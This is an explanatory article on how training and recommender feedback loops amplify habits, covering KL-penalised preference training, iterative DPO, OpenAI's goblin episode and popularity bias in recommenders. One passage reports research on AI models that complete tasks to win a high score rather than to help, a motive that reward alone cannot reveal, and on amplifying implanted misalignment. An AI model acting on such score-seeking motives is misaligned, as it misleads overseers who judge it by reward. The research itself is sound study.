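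The researchers also gave the models four or eight times as much training on a switch that none had learned before, and 15 of 20 runs learned it. Much of the seemingly permanent preference for the key came from a shortage of successful examples. The exact threshold applies only to these puzzles and models, which had at most 85 million parameters.

### Traits that the reward does not distinguish

Reinforcement learning is most likely to amplify behaviours that accompany success but don't affect the reward. For example, a checker that tests only whether a program works may give two programming styles the same score. Whichever style is more common at the start can then spread as the model learns to write working programs. The goblins in OpenAI's models were different because they increased the reward.

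A reward that depends on popularity is riskier still. Some methods train models without an answer key by rewarding whichever answer most of the sampled responses give. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, this reinforces the leading answer whether or not it is correct, and that a policy that has settled on one answer tends to stay there. One condition is that the KL penalty is too weak to outweigh the reward. More training can then strengthen a wrong answer that had an early majority.

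Geodesic also applied its model to an AI's motives. An AI might complete a coding task because it wants to help the user or because it wants a high score. If both motives lead to the same work during training, they earn the same reward, and the motive that starts out stronger gains strength, just as the more likely of two equally rewarded actions becomes more likely. In Geodesic's simulation, three runs began with different mixtures of good and bad motives. Their success rates during training were identical, but only the run that began with mostly good motives behaved well in new situations.

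This is a simplified model, and real motives may not be separate options that a policy samples one at a time. Geodesic cites an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues that found similar learning in language models, but the researchers had deliberately trained the mixture of behaviours into the models first. If the result carries over to ordinary training, a developer could not detect the problem by watching the reward. They would have to test the model in situations where the two motives lead to different actions.

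## How preference training carries behaviours from one model to the next

A habit that grows during one training run can carry over to the next model, because developers rarely build that model from scratch. They may continue training the finished model, use it as the reference model, or train its successor on its responses. Whether the habit then fades, persists or grows depends mostly on whether the reward favours it and on which reference model the next round uses.

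### What the KL penalty preserves

Preference training with a KL penalty looks for the policy with the highest average reward minus *β* times its distance from the reference model. A larger *β* means a stronger penalty. For one prompt, let *r*ᵢ be the reward for response *i*, *π*ᵢ its probability under the policy and *ρ*ᵢ its probability under the reference model. Training then maximises

Σᵢ *π*ᵢ*r*ᵢ − *β* Σᵢ *π*ᵢ log(*π*ᵢ/*ρ*ᵢ)

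Moving a tiny amount of probability from one response to another changes this total in proportion to the difference between their values of *r*ᵢ − *β* log(*π*ᵢ/*ρ*ᵢ). At the optimum no such move can raise the total, so this value must be the same for every response. Solving for *π*ᵢ gives

*π*ᵢ = *ρ*ᵢ exp(*r*ᵢ/*β*) / *Z*

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new odds between two responses are therefore the reference model's odds multiplied by exp((*r*₁ − *r*₂)/*β*). If the rewards are equal, that factor is 1, so the reference model's odds stay as they were.

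In the earlier example, a 60:40 split between equally rewarded actions grew to 90:10 within one training run that had no penalty for departing from the reference model. With a penalty, further training would eventually bring the split back to 60:40, but developers often stop long before that or use a very weak penalty. The finished model may then have a 90:10 split, and if it becomes the next reference model, the penalty will hold the next model's split at 90:10.

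### Preference collapse

The reference model's habits also affect the outcome when people do prefer one response. A reward model usually expresses preferences as log-odds, so a response that 70% of people prefer to another gets a reward that is log(70/30), or about 0.85, higher. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, pointed out that the optimal policy multiplies these odds by those of the reference model. At *β* = 1 this gives:

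| Reference model's split | People's preference | Split after training |
|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 70:30 | 70:30 |
| 90:10 | 70:30 | 95:5 |
| 10:90 | 70:30 | 21:79 |

In the second row, the model already overproduced the popular response, and training exaggerates this. If the reference model's split is extreme enough, the less popular response almost disappears. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse, and it can occur even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

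The last row is closer to lock-in. Most people prefer the first response, yet the trained model gives the second one four times out of five because the reference model did so even more often. With a penalty *β* below about 0.39, the model would give the preferred response more often than the other. But a weaker penalty also makes the policy more extreme. At *β* = 0.1, a model that started with an even split would give the majority's choice more than 99.9% of the time.

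Whether 70:30 is the right target depends on the question. If someone asks for a drink suggestion and 70% of people prefer coffee to tea, a model that sometimes suggests tea reflects real differences in taste. If 30% of raters overlooked a mistake in a calculation, the model should not repeat the mistake 30% of the time. Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty that makes the model match the raters' proportions, which suits drink suggestions better than calculations.

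They also found that when reference models compared pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, they usually gave one response a far higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more moderate. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words and so shrinks as the response gets longer. This probably makes collapse look more common than it is. One exact wording can be millions of times more likely than another even if the model expresses the two underlying opinions about equally often, because a longer answer has many more possible wordings.

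### When each model becomes the next reference

Suppose that 5% of a model's responses contain a pointless habit, and that the reward model scores these responses 0.5*β* too high. One round of training multiplies the odds of the habit by exp(0.5), or about 1.65, which raises its frequency to 8%. The optimum stays at 8% in the next round if the reference is still the original model, but the odds grow by another factor of 1.65 if the newly trained model becomes the reference.

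Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give the general formula. After *t* rounds that each reach the optimum, a response's probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(*tr*/*β*). The table also includes a compromise that Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse, in which the reference is a blend of the latest model and the original one:

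| Rounds | Original model as reference | Equal blend as reference | Latest model as reference | Latest model, no reward edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% | 8% | 5% |
| 5 | 8% | 12% | 39% | 5% |
| 10 | 8% | 13% | 89% | 5% |

Blending limits the growth, but how much depends heavily on the mixture. If the latest model had a weight of 90% instead of 50%, the habit would still eventually reach 89%, but more slowly.

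The error in the reward can be tiny. At *β* = 0.1, an edge of 0.5*β* corresponds to a judge that prefers responses with the habit 51% of the time. Iterative DPO alternates between collecting new preference pairs and training on them. According to *TPMM-DPO* (2026), it typically uses the policy from one round as the reference for the next, so a bias from noisy preferences in one round carries over into the next.

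In this model, a habit grows because the same error in the reward is repeated in every round, so parallel worlds with the same reward model would all end up with the habit. The last column shows that the habit's existing frequency does not make it grow.

Developers have a good reason to update the reference model. Huang and colleagues show that ordinary policy-gradient training can make the best response almost vanish even as the average reward rises, and recovery then takes an enormous number of steps. This can happen even if the original model gave that response at least one time in six. A penalty for departing from the original model doesn't prevent it, because a penalty weak enough to allow much improvement is too weak to protect the response. Updating the reference allows a strong penalty in every round. If each round gets close enough to its optimum, then on most prompts the model keeps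 giving the best response at least half as often as the original did.

The same arithmetic also helps a good but rare response. If it starts at 1% and has a real reward advantage of 0.5*β*, it passes 50% in the tenth round. With the original model as a fixed reference, it would stay below 2%. Updating the reference lets a good response become common even if it starts out rare, but it also removes the limit on how far a mistaken reward can push the model.

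Chen and colleagues add that the responses people compare usually come from the current model too. They prove that if people's preferences form a consistent ranking and the reference is always the latest model, the policy ends up giving only the top-ranked response, whatever its starting probabilities. If preferences are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, the policy may never settle. They simulated this process with preferences derived from human ratings of real responses, and in 4,924 cases with a consistent ranking, heavier reliance on the latest model made the policy more concentrated. They did not train language models, but the result suggests that such a loop eventually overcomes early luck but loses variety.

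### Passing a trait down the generations

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether traits grow when models learn from their predecessors. "Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further. They gave each seed model one of seven traits: mystical bliss, misalignment, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), pessimism about Nvidia's shares, or contempt for humanity. Each seed model then generated training data for the next model, and so on for several generations.

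GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100 on 12 questions. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if the score in any generation from the fourth onwards was at least 15 points above the seed model's. This definition is generous because one temporary rise is enough to meet it.

In the first kind of training, each generation was a fresh copy of the initial model, trained on its predecessor's answers through supervised fine-tuning. Amplification was rare and fragile. Superstitious optimism grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 new examples per generation, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth generation. With hundreds of examples per generation, bliss stayed about level, in one set of runs for 20 generations.

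The second kind used free-form documents instead of conversations, to imitate on a small scale how models learn from AI-written text on the internet. The researchers tested three of the traits on four models. Only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification. In the clearest examples, the trait grew with 30 documents per generation but held steady or faded with 50.

Small samples probably explain some of this erratic behaviour. If half of a model's responses show a habit, the share in a sample of 30 will typically be off by about nine percentage points, compared with less than two in a sample of 1,000. These errors can keep adding up because each generation's sample replaces the last one, whereas a Pólya urn keeps its old balls.

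Roe and colleagues also reran settings in which fine-tuning on answers had amplified a trait, making this one of the few AI experiments with something like parallel worlds. When they kept the seed model and changed only the later random choices, 43 of 170 reruns showed amplification again, 36 of them for hopelessness. When they retrained the seed model as well, only 1 of 170 did. But the retrained seed model often failed to acquire the trait. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 seed examples raised the seed model's score from about 5 to about 40, so a slightly different run could easily miss the trait. The 1-in-170 result therefore partly reflects how hard the trait was to implant.

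A trait that researchers implant may also behave differently from one the model already leans towards. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) applies a theory of how languages change as each generation learns from the last, in which repeated learning strengthens whatever the learners were already inclined to produce. Roe and colleagues mostly restarted from a model without the trait, so the theory would predict that the trait fades. A bias that the initial model already had could grow under the same procedure. Roe and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-2's political bias grew when the model trained on its own articles.

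### Why preference pairs changed the result

Roe and colleagues tested the third kind of training, DPO, with four of the traits on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They paired each response from the latest model, marked as preferred, with one from the initial model, marked as rejected. Each round continued from the previous round's model, which also served as the reference model.

Amplification was now common. Superstitious optimism and bliss rose strongly across a wide range of settings and reached the top of the scale in some runs. Contempt for humanity rose moderately, and misalignment hardly rose at all. The traits still grew when the rejected responses came from the model from two rounds earlier instead of the initial model.

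Amplification almost vanished when each round restarted from the initial model, except with a large dataset and a learning rate that did not decline during training. Even then, the scores stopped rising after the second round. This fits the compounding example, in which a fixed reference allows only one step of growth. But restarting changed both the model that training began from and the reference model, so the experiment can't show which change mattered.

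Roe and colleagues also continued from the last model when training on documents and found no significant amplification, so continuing from the last model was not enough by itself. Imitation trains the model to match a target, whereas a preference pair pushes it further in the direction that separates the preferred response from the rejected one. If the main difference is that the preferred response has more of the trait, every round pushes the model towards still more of it.

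Amplification usually made the models worse at writing. After fine-tuning on its own answers, the superstitious model eventually produced little but lucky emojis. The misaligned model trained on documents became terse and repetitive. Models trained with continual DPO mostly kept high coherence scores, though their sentences became much shorter. Their vocabulary at first became more varied as the trait grew, so the growth was not simply the result of repeating one phrase. In three runs with aggressive settings, variety and coherence later fell sharply.

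Loss of coherence offers some protection, because developers would notice a model that answers in clover emojis. It offers less protection against continual DPO, which can strengthen a trait while the model still appears to work normally.

The DPO experiment assumed that preferences consistently favour the newer model, which is the most doubtful part of the loop. The researchers built every pair so that the newer model's response won, and no person or reward model judged the responses. The results show what happens under that assumption, but not how often preferences favour the newer model. The seed examples were also extreme, the datasets were small, and no new human writing entered the loop.

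Reward models can push a model towards a behaviour in a similar way without researchers arranging it. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), a model's responses grew over three rounds of DPO to nearly three times the length of GPT-4's. Its win rate also rose, but most of that gain disappeared when the comparison controlled for length. A length penalty largely prevented the increase in length.

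*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) describes the same problem with formatting. Researchers trained Llama-3-8B with a reward model biased towards certain formats. One round on 20,000 pairs produced about as much bias as ordinary DPO did with 60,000 pairs collected in advance, and further rounds with fresh responses added more. Both methods used the same total number of judgements, but the repeated rounds let the model produce new responses that exploited the bias, which the reward model then rewarded again.

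### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI provided a commercial example in April 2026, when it explained why its models had begun to mention goblins so often in their metaphors. It saw the first clear sign in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, while investigating users' complaints that the model was too familiar in conversation. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the investigation. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI did not consider this alarming at the time.

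The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that they came mainly from ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. This personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions could explain some of this, but not why mentions of goblins increased from one model to the next. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for the responses with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. If the words had no effect on the reward, this would happen in roughly half. OpenAI did not publish the size of the advantage, so outsiders cannot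 calculate how fast it would have compounded.

The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy instructions. Training applied the reward only to responses with those instructions, but mentions in responses without them rose by nearly the same proportion. The same weights produce both kinds of response, so a change that favours goblins in one can easily favour them in the other. A blog post, *Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026), reports that use of the word "goblin" under ChatGPT's default personality fell by 3.2% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. This figure doesn't appear in the text of OpenAI's account, but if it is right, the habit spread less in everyday use than during training.

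Supervised fine-tuning then gave the habit of mentioning goblins another way to pass to the next model, because developers reused some of the models' own responses as training examples. OpenAI found many creature words in the examples for GPT-5.5, including goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Frogs also appeared, but most mentions of them were relevant to the question.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered out training examples that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It launched without the Nerdy personality but mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model in Codex's instructions not to mention such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query",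 according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. An instruction like this hides the habit without removing it from the model, so responses that a developer collects without the instruction could still pass the habit on.

### Luck or a biased reward?

The goblins are a case of cumulative advantage in the strict sense only if they spread because they were already common, not because the reward favoured them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) provides a way to tell the two apart. It proves that at the KL optimum, a behaviour becomes more common only if it tends to accompany higher rewards among the reference model's own responses. With a strong penalty, this means that responses showing the behaviour must have a higher average reward than those that don't. With a weak penalty, a few responses with very high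 rewards can determine the result.

OpenAI's audit made roughly this comparison, and its result suggests that the reward was the cause. The variety of creatures also suggests this. If one word had got ahead by luck, we would expect it to crowd out the others, whereas a reward for whimsical creatures in general would favour all of them.

But a behaviour can be common in highly rewarded answers without causing the high rewards. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are playful and that a fifth of those mention a goblin, so goblins appear in 2% of all answers. If the reward favours playfulness and training raises the share of playful answers to 90%, goblins will appear in 18% of answers, nine times as many as before, even though the reward never favoured them over other jokes. An audit would still find higher average rewards for answers with goblins, because all of them are playful. Replacing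 the goblins with another joke and scoring the answers again would show whether the word itself affected the reward.

In this example, the reward explains why the model became playful, and the model's earlier habits explain why its jokes were about goblins. Another model might have started the same training with a habit of joking about dragons. The subject of the jokes is therefore arbitrary, but this is not strict cumulative advantage, because goblins appear in a fifth of the playful answers throughout. Strict cumulative advantage would also require that share to grow, as it can within a single run when all the jokes earn the same reward.

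OpenAI's published figures don't separate these possibilities. A biased reward is the most likely main cause, given the audit and the company's conclusion that it had rewarded creature metaphors especially highly. The rise in GPT-5.5 is harder to interpret. The examples from earlier models may have been enough to sustain the habit, but the old reward may also have contributed, since training began before OpenAI found the cause. Training one copy with the reward but without the creature examples, and another with the examples but without the reward, would show how much each contributed.

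## Recommenders that learn from the clicks they cause

Users of a recommender can click only on items the system displays, much as raters in preference training can compare only responses a model produces. The system ranks the items, users look mostly at the top of the list, and the site logs their clicks. The next version of the model learns from that log, so each ranking helps determine the one after it. This loop can run even if users never see a popularity count and don't care what anyone else chose.

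### How position turns into popularity

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, start from a simple model of a click:

chance of a click = chance that the user sees the item × chance that the user likes it once seen

Whether a user clicks an item depends on whether they notice it, which is affected by its position, and on how much it appeals to them. The log doesn't separate these two factors. If there is no click, the user may have disliked the item or never noticed it.

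Suppose that everyone sees the first of two items and 40% of people see the second. The system knows nothing about either item, so it puts A first by chance. After every thousand users, it puts whichever item has more clicks in total at the top. The first thousand users would produce these results on average:

| Appeal of A | Appeal of B | Clicks on A | Clicks on B | A's share of clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
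| 30% | 30% | 300 | 120 | 71% |
| 30% | 60% | 300 | 240 | 56% |
| 30% | 90% | 300 | 360 | 45% |

In the first row the items are equally appealing, but A gets 2.5 times as many clicks and stays on top. A also stays on top in the second row, where B is twice as appealing. B can overtake from second place only if its appeal is more than 2.5 times A's. Collecting more data doesn't help, because each additional thousand users split their clicks the same way.

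The response curve here has a large jump at the halfway mark. With equal items, A's share of new clicks is 29% when it is behind and 71% when it is ahead, only because of the layout. In the second row, A gets 56% of clicks in worlds where it starts on top and 17% in worlds where B does, so A can stay on top even though it is the worse item. Frequent updates would make this less likely. If the system re-ranked the items after every click, B would get ahead by luck about three times in four while the totals were still small, and would then almost certainly stay ahead.

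### Items that nobody sees

Self-correction is possible only if people can find the unpopular option. Visitors to the Music Lab could scroll through all 48 songs even when the site ranked them by downloads. By contrast, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese app that selects from billions of videos and sends 10 to 20 at a time to a user's phone. A video the app never selects gets no clicks, however good it is, so the system never collects the evidence that would lead it to promote the video.

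Measuring clicks per display instead of total clicks does not solve this problem. Suppose a screen has room for only one item, and A and B both appeal to 30% of people. The system tries each ten times, and by chance A gets four clicks and B gets one. It then displays A, which seems to have the higher click rate. After thousands of displays, the estimate for A falls to its true value of 30%, but this is still above the 10% estimate for B. The system never displays B again, so the estimate for B never changes.

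The system therefore corrects its overestimates of items but not its underestimates. Even if B appealed to 40% of people, it would have about a 5% chance of getting at most one click in ten displays. In a catalogue of a million such items, nearly 50,000 would get that few clicks. Not being shown is harsher than having a low visible download count, which may put people off a song but leaves them free to try it.

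### What the simulations assumed about users

Researchers outside the large platforms can rarely experiment on a live recommender, so they have mostly studied this loop with simulated users. Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, combined models of consumer choice with working recommendation algorithms. They found that common algorithms could not recommend products with little sales history, even ones buyers would have rated well, and that this could make popular products even more popular.

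They also explained why users may not notice. Suppose ten readers each buy two books, with no title bought twice. A recommender then persuades each of them to buy the same bestseller as a third book. Each reader now has a wider range of books, but one title accounts for a third of all sales.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users who had fixed tastes and a good idea of how much they would enjoy each item. At each step, a user chose the item for which expected enjoyment multiplied by rank⁻⁰·⁸ was highest. A user would therefore choose the tenth item over the first only if they expected to enjoy it about six times as much.

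The researchers measured how much more each user's choices overlapped with those of the most similar user than they would have under ideal recommendations. When they trained the algorithms only once, this extra overlap was small and soon disappeared. When they retrained the algorithms at every step, it kept growing, without a matching gain in how much users enjoyed their choices. Users who enjoyed their choices less also tended to have more extra overlap.

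This suggests that retraining causes the harm, but some of the difference may come from the initial training data. The algorithms that trained once learned from 50 steps of behaviour without recommendations, whereas those that retrained started after only 10.

*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) simulated far more passive users, who picked films from their recommendations by rank alone. The simulation began with a million real film ratings from 6,040 people and ran for 20 rounds. The average popularity of the recommended films rose under all three algorithms, and the share of the catalogue recommended to anyone fell. The recorded tastes of women, who made up 28% of the users, drifted further from their starting point than those of men.

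The simulated users picked films without regard to taste, so they could not correct a bad ranking by skipping the top film. The simulation therefore shows how the loop behaves when nothing opposes it. Mansoury and colleagues also argued mathematically that popularity bias must grow, but their argument assumes that the recommended films are always more popular than the average film in the data.

A more detailed simulation, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), found that the result depends on the market and the algorithm. It used purchase records from Amazon and listening records from the music site Last.fm, retrained eight algorithms every month for two simulated years, and varied how often users followed recommendations. With the Amazon data, the Gini coefficient for one algorithm was 0.71 when users ignored its recommendations and 0.95 when they always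 followed them. With the Last.fm data, the differences were small. The top tracks gained almost no new listeners, although existing listeners played them more.

In both markets, concentration grew more slowly over time. A market can level off with the wrong items on top, so this slowing is not self-correction. Individual users' choices also narrowed over time, no matter how often they followed recommendations. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute this to the feedback loop. But when the simulated users chose for themselves, 80% of the items they considered were either generally popular or old favourites, so their choices would probably have narrowed without a recommender.

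### Evidence from live platforms

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment, which found that concentration decreased. The experiment covered 8.5 million Netflix subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix made during that time.

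The improvements moved both recommendations and viewing away from the most popular 5% of titles. Concentration, measured as the sum of the titles' squared shares, fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. For plays, this measure is the chance that two chosen at random are of the same title. Total viewing time rose by 0.37%. Nearly all the benefit went to moderately popular titles, and the less popular half of the catalogue barely gained.

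Aridor and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix, suggest that a recommender falls back on popular titles when it can't predict whether someone would like a less popular one. A better algorithm learns more from the same few plays, so it does this less often. The least popular titles may still have too little data, or too few potential fans, for a better algorithm to help. The experiment shows that popularity bias doesn't have to grow as recommenders develop. It can't show how much of the existing bias came from the feedback loop, because both groups used a system that had learned from years of its own recommendations.

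A much smaller intervention on the Chinese video app had a surprisingly long effect. For a week in 2022, the app made a random group of users more likely to see short videos of celebrities telling them to go to bed. It did this only between 1 and 5 a.m. and stopped for each user as soon as one such video appeared. About 18% of the group saw a reminder, compared with 2% of the other users. The group's late-night use of the app rose by 15% that week and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later.

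Luo and colleagues think that the app had shown some people too few celebrity videos to learn that they liked them, and that the reminder supplied the missing evidence, which changed what the system recommended. The recommendations did change for at least eight weeks, which supports this explanation. However, games and anime gained more than celebrity entertainment did, and people who stay up later may simply watch different things. If the explanation is right, one extra display can release an item from the trap in the one-slot example. The effect on total use of the app had disappeared by the seventh week after the campaign.

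The loop can also keep a better algorithm from replacing an established one. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) describes this problem at the games platform Roblox. When a company tests a new recommender on a small share of users, the new system learns mostly from behaviour that the old one shaped. As a result, the company may underestimate the new system and reject it.

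### Recommenders built on language models

A language model can read a description of a film that nobody has watched yet, so it doesn't depend entirely on past clicks. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds that ready-made language models often favour popular items less than traditional recommenders do. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that careful instructions can reduce this bias further. But a benchmark study, *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025), still found the bias in the models' recommendations.

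A ready-made model's preference for famous films comes from its training text, not from clicks on its own recommendations. The feedback loop begins only when developers retrain the model on those clicks. A weak initial bias is good news, but it doesn't tell us whether retraining would strengthen it.

*LLM Biases* (2026) describes one way a recommender could enlarge the lead of items that already appear often in a user's history. A mechanism called attention assigns a weight to each appearance of an item, and the weights add up to one. If all the items match the current request equally well, an item that fills six of the ten places in the history gets 60% of the attention. This alone resembles a Pólya urn, which preserves a lead without enlarging it. If the model also learned during training to score frequent items as better matches, their share of attention would exceed their share of the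 history.

According to *Bridging Semantic Understanding and Popularity Bias with LLMs* (2026), most remedies for these models are still basic, such as moving popular items down the list afterwards. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a 15-day live trial on the shopping site 1688, in which a new training method led a recommender to show more of the less popular products. Users clicked on these products more often per display, and total sales value rose by 3.4%. The previous version had apparently been missing less popular products that people wanted.

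### Showing some items at random

The most direct fix is to show some items regardless of their past clicks. In the one-slot example, showing B at random a few hundred times would reveal how appealing it really is.

Showing random items loses clicks because most of them are worse than the items they replace. Suppose that users click on 10% of the system's usual choices and 2% of random ones. Giving 5% of displays to random items would lose 4% of clicks. It takes nearly 800 displays to estimate a 2% click rate with a typical error of half a percentage point, so testing a million items would take almost 800 million displays. Large platforms therefore have to be selective about what they try.

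Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, tested a selective version on a Google short-video service with billions of users. They reserved some recommendation slots for videos that were new or had few positive reactions, choosing ones similar to what each user had already watched. They divided the videos as well as the users, so that each group saw only its own videos. In an ordinary trial, a video discovered by one group would soon have reached the other, hiding part of the effect.

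Once a video received a set number of positive reactions, it lost its reserved places and had to compete normally. Su and colleagues counted only the reactions that came after that. Over three months, the number of videos with more than 10,000 such reactions was 48% higher than in the comparison group, and the number with more than 10 million was 54% higher. This is strong evidence that the usual system had been under-recommending videos that could succeed. Some of the increase came from creators, who responded by making more videos that did well.

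The benefit to viewers is harder to measure. When Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks, fewer of those users were active and satisfied each day, and the loss grew over time. This suggests that a larger choice of videos matters, but the hidden videos included established favourites as well as obscure ones.

They also tried a method that needs no reserved places. The system gave each video a random score within the range its data made plausible. The range was wide for videos with little data, so some of these got high scores and reached users, while videos with a lot of data kept roughly their usual scores. Over six weeks, the number of satisfied daily users rose, so exploration doesn't have to make a service worse, even in the short run.

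### Weighting clicks by the chance of being seen

The other standard repair corrects the log instead of the display. Inverse propensity weighting gives each click a weight of one divided by the chance that the user saw the item. In the two-item example, everyone saw A, so each click on it counts once. Only 40% of users saw B, so each click on it counts 1/0.4, or 2.5 times. If the two items are equally appealing, B's 120 clicks become 300, the same as A's. If B is twice as appealing, its 240 clicks become 600, and the next model puts it first.

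To use these weights, a site has to know how often users see each position. Joachims and colleagues measured this on a search engine for scientific articles by swapping the top result with one from a random position among the first 21. If an article gets a quarter as many clicks in tenth place as in first, users are about a quarter as likely to see tenth place as first. The lowest figure they found was about 12%, which gives a weight of 8.3. The swaps make some searches worse, but a site needs them only for a short trial. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) avoids the swaps by using old logs in which different ranking systems had put the same results in different positions.

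Large weights also magnify chance. The table assumes 1,000 displays of an item that appeals to 30% of the people who see it:

| Chance of being seen | Weight per click | Expected clicks | Typical error in the estimated appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 300 | 1.4 points |
| 12% | 8.3 | 36 | 4.9 points |
| 1% | 100 | 3 | 17 points |

In the last row, one extra click raises the estimate by 10 percentage points. Matching the accuracy of the first row would take about 140 times as many displays.

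Sites can limit this problem by capping the weights, but the cap brings back some of the original bias. With a maximum weight of 10, the typical chance error in the last row falls below two points, but the average estimate is 3% instead of 30%.

Joachims and colleagues observed this trade-off in simulated searches. The unweighted method did better with few clicks but stopped improving as clicks accumulated, while the weighted method came close to the performance of a system trained on complete expert ratings. On the real search engine, a weighted model trained on about 7,200 clicks beat the engine's hand-tuned ranking formula.

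The weights are only as good as the model of what users see. For example, if people click on the first result because they trust the search engine, correcting for visibility alone still leaves that result with an advantage. Mistakes about rarely seen positions matter most. Joachims and colleagues found that overestimating a small chance of being seen did little harm, but underestimating it could do a lot of harm because the weights then became too large.

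Weighting clicks can't help an item that the system never displays, because the item has no clicks to weight. A recommender that never shows items below a cut-off therefore needs some exploration before weighting can work for its whole catalogue. Neither weighting nor exploration corrects for any changes that earlier recommendations made to users' tastes, which would affect clicks even on a random list.

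## Loops that pass through users' beliefs and ratings

A recommender can change what its users like, and a chatbot has more ways to do so because it also explains, argues and advises. Users' new opinions then affect their later conversations and ratings, which developers may use to train the next model.

The Music Lab measured quality using people who had never seen a chart, so the measure stayed the same however the charts moved. Developers have no fixed standard like this if their raters have spent a year talking to the model. A rater may prefer the answer that sounds familiar, even without knowing which of the two is more common. Popularity could then move towards what raters judge to be good, as self-correction requires, while their judgments move towards whatever is already popular.

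### Tastes that follow the model

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe this loop mathematically in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. In each round, users pick their favourite from several responses, and the next model learns to imitate their picks. Users' tastes then move partway towards what the new model produces.

Suppose there are only two possible responses, A and B, and each user sees two samples. If A's share of the current model's responses is *x*, and users who see one of each pick A with probability *p*, then A's share in the next model is *x*² + 2*x*(1 − *x*)*p*, as in van de Rijt's experiment with limited access to the unpopular option. If users' tastes are fixed, the response that most of them prefer eventually wins, even if it starts out rare. But if the model's responses change users' tastes, *p* changes too.

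For example, A might start with 90% of responses although only 40% of users prefer it. If users whose tastes had moved fully to A would pick it 88% of the time, the formula gives:

| How far tastes move towards the model each round | What happens | Eventual winner |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | B overtakes A in round 12 | B |
| 1% of the way | B overtakes A in round 16 | B |
| 10% of the way | Most users prefer A after round 3 | A |

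In the last row, the model changes users' minds before they can correct it. Wei and colleagues prove that any response with distinct features can win permanently if the model and its users both start close enough to that response.

They also prove that mixing enough fixed reference data into every round makes the outcome the same wherever the process starts. In the two-response example, if the reference data contained equal amounts of A and B, it would have to make up more than a third of the training data. At 10%, whichever response got ahead would settle at about 93%. The remedy works only if the reference data stays independent of the model, and new writing by the model's own users might not be.

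Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In his example, a platform predicts how long people will watch a video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently, which makes people watch them longer. Suppose a video's own appeal is worth one minute of viewing and each predicted minute adds 0.8 minutes. Repeated retraining then brings the prediction to five minutes, wherever it starts. If each predicted minute added 1.5 minutes, predictions would grow without limit, but a strong enough penalty on large predictions would make them settle. Whenever predictions settle in this example, a video with twice the appeal gets twice the prediction.

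That ranking can fail if some videos benefit more from prominence than others. A video worth one minute that gains 0.9 minutes for each predicted minute ends up at ten minutes, while one worth two minutes that gains 0.5 ends up at four. The less appealing video would rank higher in every parallel world, so the error would not depend on early luck.

The two results differ because Hardt assumes that part of people's response never changes, whereas in Wei and colleagues' model all of it can drift. Part of users' response is more likely to stay fixed when they can check an answer, for example by running a program, than when they are judging its tone.

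### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that people and language models could lead each other into false beliefs. In their formal model, people estimate an unknown number, and each takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement every round. A chatbot combines everyone's current beliefs and reports the result. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier belief, so they count the same evidence twice.

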